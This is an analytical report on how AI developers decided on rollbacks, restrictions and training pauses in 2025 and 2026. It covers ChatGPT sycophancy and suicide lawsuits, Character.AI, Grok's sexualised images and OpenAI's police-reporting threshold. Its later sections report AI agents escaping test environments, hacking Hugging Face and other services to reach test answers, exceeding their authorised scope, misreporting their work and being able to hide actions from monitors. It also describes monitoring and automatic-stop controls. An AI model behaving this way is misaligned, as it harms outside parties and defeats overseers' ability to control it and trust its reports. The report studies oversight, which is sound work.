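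Some staff noticed the problem before release. Two New York Times reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on a small share of users, who liked one called HH best and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI gives a similar account, saying it had to choose between good test results and the impressions of a few expert testers. It went with the test results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

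OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy because it did not measure it before a release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too. If OpenAI had promised not to release any version that flattered people more than the last one in a fixed set of conversations, its testers could have cited a test result as well as their impressions.

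OpenAI acted quickly once the update was out. It watched the feedback for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Complaints from users were enough to prompt this, with no lawsuit or regulator involved. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

But the version OpenAI restored, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the harm that the latest version had added.

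OpenAI also changed how it approves releases, promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the new version and nobody can measure the problem precisely. This promise covers every later model, so it goes further than a repair. How much it changed the company's priorities is less clear. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. OpenAI can pursue that goal without making its chatbot flatter users, but HH had won its trial partly because people came back to it more often.

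OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users within days because people missed it. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it had little to lose by doing so. OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

### Adam Raine and the lawsuits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By March 2025 he was talking to it about suicide, and he died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. Tuquero (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes chat excerpts from the court records in which ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign for his family to find and offered to help him write a note. Fortune (2025) reported that the parents also allege OpenAI's systems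 detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in its reply to the court that Adam had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI argues that the family quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

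Even if OpenAI is right about the 100 times, this is a poor defence of its safeguards, because it was fairly clear by the tenth time that the advice was not working. A company could require a trained person to read the conversation at that point, whether or not the chatbot has written anything harmful.

OpenAI could not have applied such a rule. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. The parents' allegation could still be true if software rated the messages but nobody acted on the ratings. Either way, a strict threshold, such as acting on a single conversation that encourages a child to carry out a suicide plan, could have helped Adam only if somebody was checking for such conversations.

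OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on the day the parents sued. It introduced parental controls in late September, five weeks after the lawsuit and more than five months after Adam's death. Parents can limit when their children use ChatGPT, and OpenAI may notify parents if it detects signs of acute distress in a child. In October it updated its model to recognise distress better, and it began building a system to estimate which users were under 18. In August 2026 it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

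The lawsuit probably sped up these changes, but it did not start all of them. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems told colleagues about his team's work on protecting vulnerable users. GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, came out almost three weeks before the parents sued. Tuquero asked how long OpenAI had been working on parental controls and got no answer.

OpenAI did not publish a condition for relaxing its restrictions either. On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. Altman may have seen good internal evidence, but outsiders had no stated level of harm to check his claim against.

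Most of OpenAI's changes were repairs, because it kept offering a chatbot that people could confide in. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's safety online, told Tuquero that mentioning a helpline and then continuing the conversation does not interrupt harmful use. He wanted companies to stop their chatbots from discussing mental health crises. That would be a change of course, but it would also take those conversations away from users they help.

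The number of lawsuits kept growing. Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025 over deaths and other mental health emergencies. In December, an estate filed the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide, according to Fortune (2025). A San Francisco court began coordinating similar cases in February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026).

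### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with one of these characters. His mother sued that October, and the company denied her allegations. On the day she sued, it introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

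The company went much further on 29 October 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would no longer be able to have open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, describes the pressure on the company by then. Two families in Texas had accused it of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. The families alleged that a chatbot had told one of them to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how seven companies' chatbots affected children. Earlier that month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism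 had found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

Character.AI gave questions from regulators as one of its reasons for the change, according to MLex (2025). It did not cite a number of injuries, and it does not appear to have set such a number in advance. By then, about 20 months had passed since Sewell's death.

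This was the clearest change of course among the five cases, because the company stopped offering its main product to a whole group of users instead of trying again to make it safe for them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the change a "good first step" but worried about children who had become emotionally dependent on a character and would suddenly lose it. She also pointed out that the features that create dependence remained for adults.

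In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle lawsuits with families in several states, including the one over Sewell's death. If the US rule on three settled or lost lawsuits had applied to chatbots, these settlements could have triggered it, but only about six weeks after Character.AI shut minors out.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

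In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit pictures on the site with Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. People soon began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 65 percent of all the images Grok posted on X in that period. It also estimated that about 23,000 of the sexualised images appeared to show children.

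xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic images of real people, but the company had not published an amount of abuse at which it would switch the feature off. It could have taken a similar sample itself on the first day, and with a rate anywhere near 65 percent, almost any threshold would have been enough. The users' own reactions would not have revealed the problem, because the people who asked for the pictures got what they wanted. The people in the pictures were harmed, and many of them may never have used Grok.

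On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothes, and the British government called the change insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said it had stopped Grok's account on the site from making such edits, including for paying users.

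Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made with Grok. This does not necessarily contradict the campaign group's estimate, which included pictures of people in underwear and swimwear. A developer setting a threshold would have had to decide in advance which of these pictures counted.

Both restrictions were repairs to one feature. The second seems to have greatly reduced the number of such images in public posts, but not everywhere else. In early February, Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues to the Grok chatbot, and it often produced sexualised versions, even when they told it that the person had not agreed. A count of public posts would therefore have overstated the repair's success. The European Commission had opened its own investigation a week before the reporters' test.

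### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

OpenAI had a written threshold for deciding when to report a user to the police. It required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that sues the company. This is a kind of risk threshold, though it describes the harm and its probability in words rather than numbers. It applies to one person at a time, not to the total harm a product does.

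In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers looked at it, and the company banned the account. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered telling the police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026), but it decided the case did not meet the threshold for doing so. On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

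Families of the victims allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended alerting the police and that the company's leaders overruled the team. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) also reports their claim that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision. OpenAI's chief strategy officer called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved.

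Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister. She explained that OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

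If this change came before the attack, as her wording suggests, OpenAI might have reported the account in time by applying the new criteria to users it had already banned. A company that decides its threshold was too high has reason to think it missed some cases under the old one. It cannot review every old conversation, but it could start with the short list of accounts that reviewers had debated and then banned.

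The ban also failed, because the attacker opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. A lower threshold would not have fixed this, because the fault was in OpenAI's response.

A report to the police might not have prevented the attack, although British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, argues that one phone call could have, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The police already knew the attacker. They had visited her home over her mental health, and had once taken guns from the house and later returned them to their legal owner. A column in Diario Las Américas, *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía* (2026), adds that the police had never had possession of the main weapon used at the school. A report might have led them to search again, or only to make another visit.

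One missed attacker is not enough evidence to decide how low the threshold should be, because lowering it also means reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers at the invented chatbot company refer 1,000 users to the police in a year under a looser standard, and four of them would otherwise have carried out an attack that the police can prevent. The police visit the other 996 needlessly. By the formula for weighing a needless response against a delay, the referrals are worthwhile if an attack is at least 249 times as bad as a needless police visit. Most people would say it is. But if only one of the 1,000 would have attacked, an attack would have to be at least 999 times as bad, and that number rises further as the company reports people on weaker evidence.

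Researchers disagree about how well anyone can make such judgements. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist working out a murder from somebody planning one. He thinks a credible threat becomes clear only from a pattern over many sessions. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University warned that monitoring could flag minority groups unfairly. People may also stop asking chatbots for help if they fear that their chats could reach the police.

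OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still describes the company's standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording is almost the same as before, but the company now accepts different evidence that the standard has been met, so an outsider could not have told from the wording that the threshold had moved, or how far. That month, Altman apologised to the town for not having alerted the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to DW.

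OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and claims that they are helping to disrupt violent plans. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many reports led to arrests. Without this information, outsiders can't estimate how many reports were false alarms. One of the two cases OpenAI cited concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

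OpenAI has promised a public report on violence and other safety issues every six months from early 2027, but it has not said which figures it will include. Besides the revised criteria, it also announced two other fixes: ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, and it would be able to end conversations with users who keep returning to the idea of hurting someone.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares ChatGPT to a therapist, because California law requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies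 that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

### What led to the decisions

| Case | Harm people saw | Threshold beforehand | What prompted the decision | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattery, and encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | None for sycophancy | Users' complaints | Two days from full release to the first fix | Rollback and new launch checks |
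| ChatGPT and suicide | Deaths and mental health crises, with the cause in dispute | No published number | Internal work, then lawsuits and press reports | More than five months from Adam Raine's death to parental controls | Mostly repairs, later a separate version for teenagers |
| Character.AI | Suicides and alleged abuse of minors | No published number | Lawsuits, regulators and press reports | 20 months from Sewell Setzer's death to the announcement | Change of course for minors |
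| Grok's image editing | Sexualised images of real people, including children | A ban on pornographic images of real people, but no number | Public anger, press reports and governments | About two weeks to the first restriction | Repairs |
| Reports to the police | Eight people killed | A written standard, but no number | Advice from experts, then the attack, press reports and ministers | Eight months from the ban to the attack, with the criteria apparently changed in between | Looser criteria and other repairs |

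As far as the public record shows, no company used a number set in advance to decide any of the five cases. The only company that applied a written threshold to a particular case decided, as a result, not to call the police. Much of the pressure in the cases of ChatGPT and suicide, Character.AI, and Grok came from lawsuits, press reports or regulators. These also contributed to the promises OpenAI made after Tumbler Ridge, though OpenAI says it had loosened its criteria earlier. The flattering update was the only case in which a company made a quick decision without pressure from these sources.

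The companies were slower to act on the gravest harm. OpenAI and xAI responded within days or weeks to flattery and images that anyone could see. Major changes after the deaths of two teenagers took much longer, because the conversations were private and the families had to find them first. It was also easier to undo an update or restrict one feature than to close a product to minors. A harm threshold would therefore be most useful for private conversations, where a company can count signs of harm that the public cannot see.

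These five cases are not a fair sample of how companies make such decisions. They are well known because somebody sued, complained or wrote about them, so they exaggerate the influence of lawsuits and the press. A company that checked its figures every week and quietly withdrew a harmful update would not appear in the table, and neither would one that never discovered the harm. Five cases would be too few to prove much even if they were chosen at random. If preset numbers decided 45 percent of all such changes, a random sample of five would still have about a 5 percent chance of including none of those changes. A better estimate would need a list of every rollback and restriction, including unreported ones, with the figures the company had at the time.

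## When unauthorised actions by AI agents led to pauses

The companies in those five cases changed products already in public use. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed work on models that were not yet available to the public, mostly after AI agents had taken actions nobody had authorised. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Because these pauses affected training and testing, they came closer to a change of course than most chatbot repairs do.

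### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped the closed test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI was using a more capable, unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails. The models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that the models accessed a limited amount of private data, and that OpenAI called the incident its most severe of this kind.

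Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. A company that counted only harm to its users would have recorded no harm.

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research tasks where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It checked each task before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, while the company ran smaller experiments. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays", and that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

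No published rule required these pauses. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the company's published plan for handling incidents has no threshold. OpenAI had also not published a condition for resuming. On 18 August it wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended, before starting the largest run. It started the run ten days later because its new safety and security requirements were in place. Outsiders could not tell how much evidence OpenAI had wanted or how much it had obtained.

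Smaller incidents had occurred before July. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a model that uploaded a file to a public hosting service in October 2025, and a group of agents that did much the same in April 2026. If a company had promised to have outsiders inspect all its test environments after two such near misses in a year, the inspection would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face. This assumes OpenAI knew about both events at the time. It may have found them later, since it began a broad review of its models' activity after July.

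### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places a model at this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

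OpenAI wrote down this condition and a response to it years before it had a model like Astra. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company never plans to release it. The company reached its conclusion one evening and announced it the next day. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and allowed the rest to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

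OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. It had introduced stricter controls 25 days earlier, when it could not yet rule this out. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because if Astra had turned out not to be Critical, the result would have been some unnecessary delay.

The commitment worked well as a trigger, but it didn't specify how much protection would be enough. OpenAI wrote the stricter controls after the results came in, and it decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Some of its evidence was strong. It had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of these tests, and that Astra never tried. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark,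 so if Astra had tried in 5 percent of cases, the company could have called the result either a great improvement or a failure.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

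Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused some training. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that the training pause covered its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and that it had also halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities.

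The training pause had probably begun before Axios published Anthropic's claim about its guardrails. Both statements could still be true if Anthropic was describing guardrails it had just improved. But its Responsible Scaling Policy contains no threshold for harm that has already happened, so nobody outside the company could have predicted that these two incidents would lead it to pause training, or for how long.

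### The September incident and the wider pause

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. A second model, which OpenAI uses to monitor training, detected this, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

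This time OpenAI already had a relevant rule. It had said in August that staff get a highest-priority alert when its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule applied to the activity that set off the alert, but OpenAI paused far more than that. No published rule called for such a wide pause or set its length.

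Even the reason for the pause is not entirely clear. OpenAI later linked it to the incident of 20 September, while 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) tied the announcement to a growing number of reports about agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. Both may have contributed. If OpenAI had named a trigger in advance, people would not have had to infer it from news reports.

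In August, OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of its research systems from the internet and expanded its monitoring. A model got through the isolation only 23 days after the company restarted its largest run, but the monitoring detected it. A company that had made its restart depend on isolation alone would have had to conclude that it restarted too early. The judgment is less harsh if the restart depended on both safeguards, because the monitoring worked.

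### How the September pause ended

When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported. It resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this on 23 October.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some escaped to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That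 conclusion doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

OpenAI could have set a more exact condition. For example, it could have promised to resume only after 3,000 attempts to escape from the repaired environment had all failed. By the rule of three, it could then have been 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. If a training run had a million agent sessions and one in a hundred led to an attempt, there would be 10,000 attempts, and up to ten could still succeed. OpenAI would therefore still have needed monitoring, also because a model under training might try something that the testers' agents had not. But everyone could have seen whether OpenAI met its condition, especially if an outside laboratory had run the test.

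Outside checking was limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the safety of advanced AI, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

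### GPT-6.1 Astra fails a release test

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing laziness, which is when the model gives up on a difficult task. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones.

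After the flattering update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. This decision was consistent with that promise, and it was easier than a withdrawal because no customer had the model yet. But OpenAI also gave up a model that was better than its predecessors in ways customers would probably have noticed.

But OpenAI has not published the bar. If it had promised that a model would exceed its authority in no more than one in 10,000 test tasks, outside testers could check the next release against the same number. The trade-off makes publication more important, because a company under pressure to sell a more persistent agent could slightly lower an unpublished bar without outsiders knowing. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. A good result for one version evidently does not guarantee one for the next, so the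 company would have to repeat the test for each version.

### Reviews at each stage of development

In November, OpenAI described its current safeguards for research, internal use and after release. During research, models train without access to the live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached it anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once a model passes the review for internal use, employees can connect it to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring.

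Every research task in which a model acts as an agent now also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In the guidelines it published in September, OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, and that any one be able to veto the run. They would include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

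Several vetoes are better than one. If three managers each had a 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw and judged independently, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But managers at one company who read the same document and feel the same pressure to keep up with rivals do not judge independently.

The automatic stop matters more, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement during an incident. If the system that issues the stop commands fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it works again. OpenAI has thus turned what happened on 20 September into a written trigger with a written response, but only for contact with the internet during research. The company has not published a comparable trigger, either a number or an event, for models in internal use or on sale.

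OpenAI has also started to let outsiders look at some of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they get much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

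The terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, look more useful for checking a decision rule. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined. If a company had written a condition for restarting training, an evaluator with these rights could report that the company had restarted before meeting it.

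### Anthropic delays a model without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that Anthropic now required better alignment and security than it had, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

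Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models, and Scripps News reports that Amodei described these delays as costly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also now wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

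Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and that the 14-day rule exempts safety research, with Anthropic itself deciding which research qualifies.

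These objections are fair, but most of them concern how little outsiders can verify, and Anthropic could fix that.

| | What Anthropic has announced | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Better alignment and security than it had | Named tests with pass marks, published before the work begins |
| Length | At least six weeks, or longer if progress is unsatisfactory | A planned start date, published before it passes |
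| Decision | Anthropic decides when it is satisfied | An outside evaluator confirms the test results and the actual start |
| Releases | General release on hold until filters against misuse improve | The largest share of dangerous requests that may get past the filters |

The evaluator could confirm the results without publishing the security tests if Anthropic objects that the details would help thieves. Anthropic has already started working with embedded evaluators, so this would be a small addition.

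Anthropic itself made a similar point in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the company argued against a pause by a single developer and said a slowdown is credible only if each company can verify that the others have stopped, since training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". An unverified voluntary delay can still improve a model's safety, but rivals and regulators can't base their own decisions on it.

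It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks may now bring about as much improvement as twelve weeks did then. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost the company little, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it.

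### Judgement or thresholds made up afterwards

| Decision | Trigger | Condition written beforehand? | Response written beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause and longer hold | Harm that had happened | No published threshold | No |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | A capability threshold that Astra might have reached | Yes | Yes, but not the exact safeguards |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Harm that had happened | No published threshold | No |
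| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | Yes, since August | Only for the affected activity |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | A failed release test | A general promise, with no published pass mark | Yes |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A new internal standard | No | No |

People who trust the companies' judgement can point to how often the companies stopped when nothing forced them to. OpenAI paused after harm far below its published thresholds, and Anthropic delayed a model although no harm had occurred. A company that did only what its written rules required would have carried on in several of these cases. In September, Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed". RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares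 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), called several of Anthropic's measures costly, including the transfer of researchers to safety work.

A promise to stop after any break-in at an outside organisation would have covered the case in which a model hacked another company to find the answers to a test, without anyone having to foresee the motive, which might also have been hard to predict.

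Critics argue that the companies decided what was intolerable only after it had happened, and then decided just as freely when to resume. Amodei writes in his essay that he believes AI can be built safely, and makes the very broad promise that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what evidence would change his mind, so his promise has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2023 promise to change its plans if the balance of risks shifted.

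The public also hears mainly about incidents that led to a pause. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it has publicly linked broad pauses to only a few events. Many of the others may have been trivial, but without a threshold, outsiders can't tell why OpenAI stopped training after some incidents and not others, or check whether it would treat the next serious one the same way.

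The critics are right about the first pauses, but a rule that a company writes after one incident is in place before the next. In July, OpenAI had no published rule for a break-in. By August it had a 30-minute rule for serious alerts, and by November it had an automatic stop. The new rule will be tested when it interrupts an expensive training run. Outsiders could judge whether it holds if OpenAI published how often the stop was triggered, how long each halt lasted and who allowed the work to resume.

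## Why companies, regulators and critics disagree on the threshold

No government appears to have ordered any of the pauses of 2026. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that define serious harm from AI, but a developer whose model causes such harm usually only has to report it. Developers, officials and critics disagree about proposals for stronger consequences. They disagree more about which harms count and who has to prove that a model is dangerous than about how much harm should trigger those consequences.

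### Harm figures in American law

California's legislature first tried to tie a ban on releasing models to a specific amount of harm in SB 1047, a bill it passed in 2024. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required them to have a way to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

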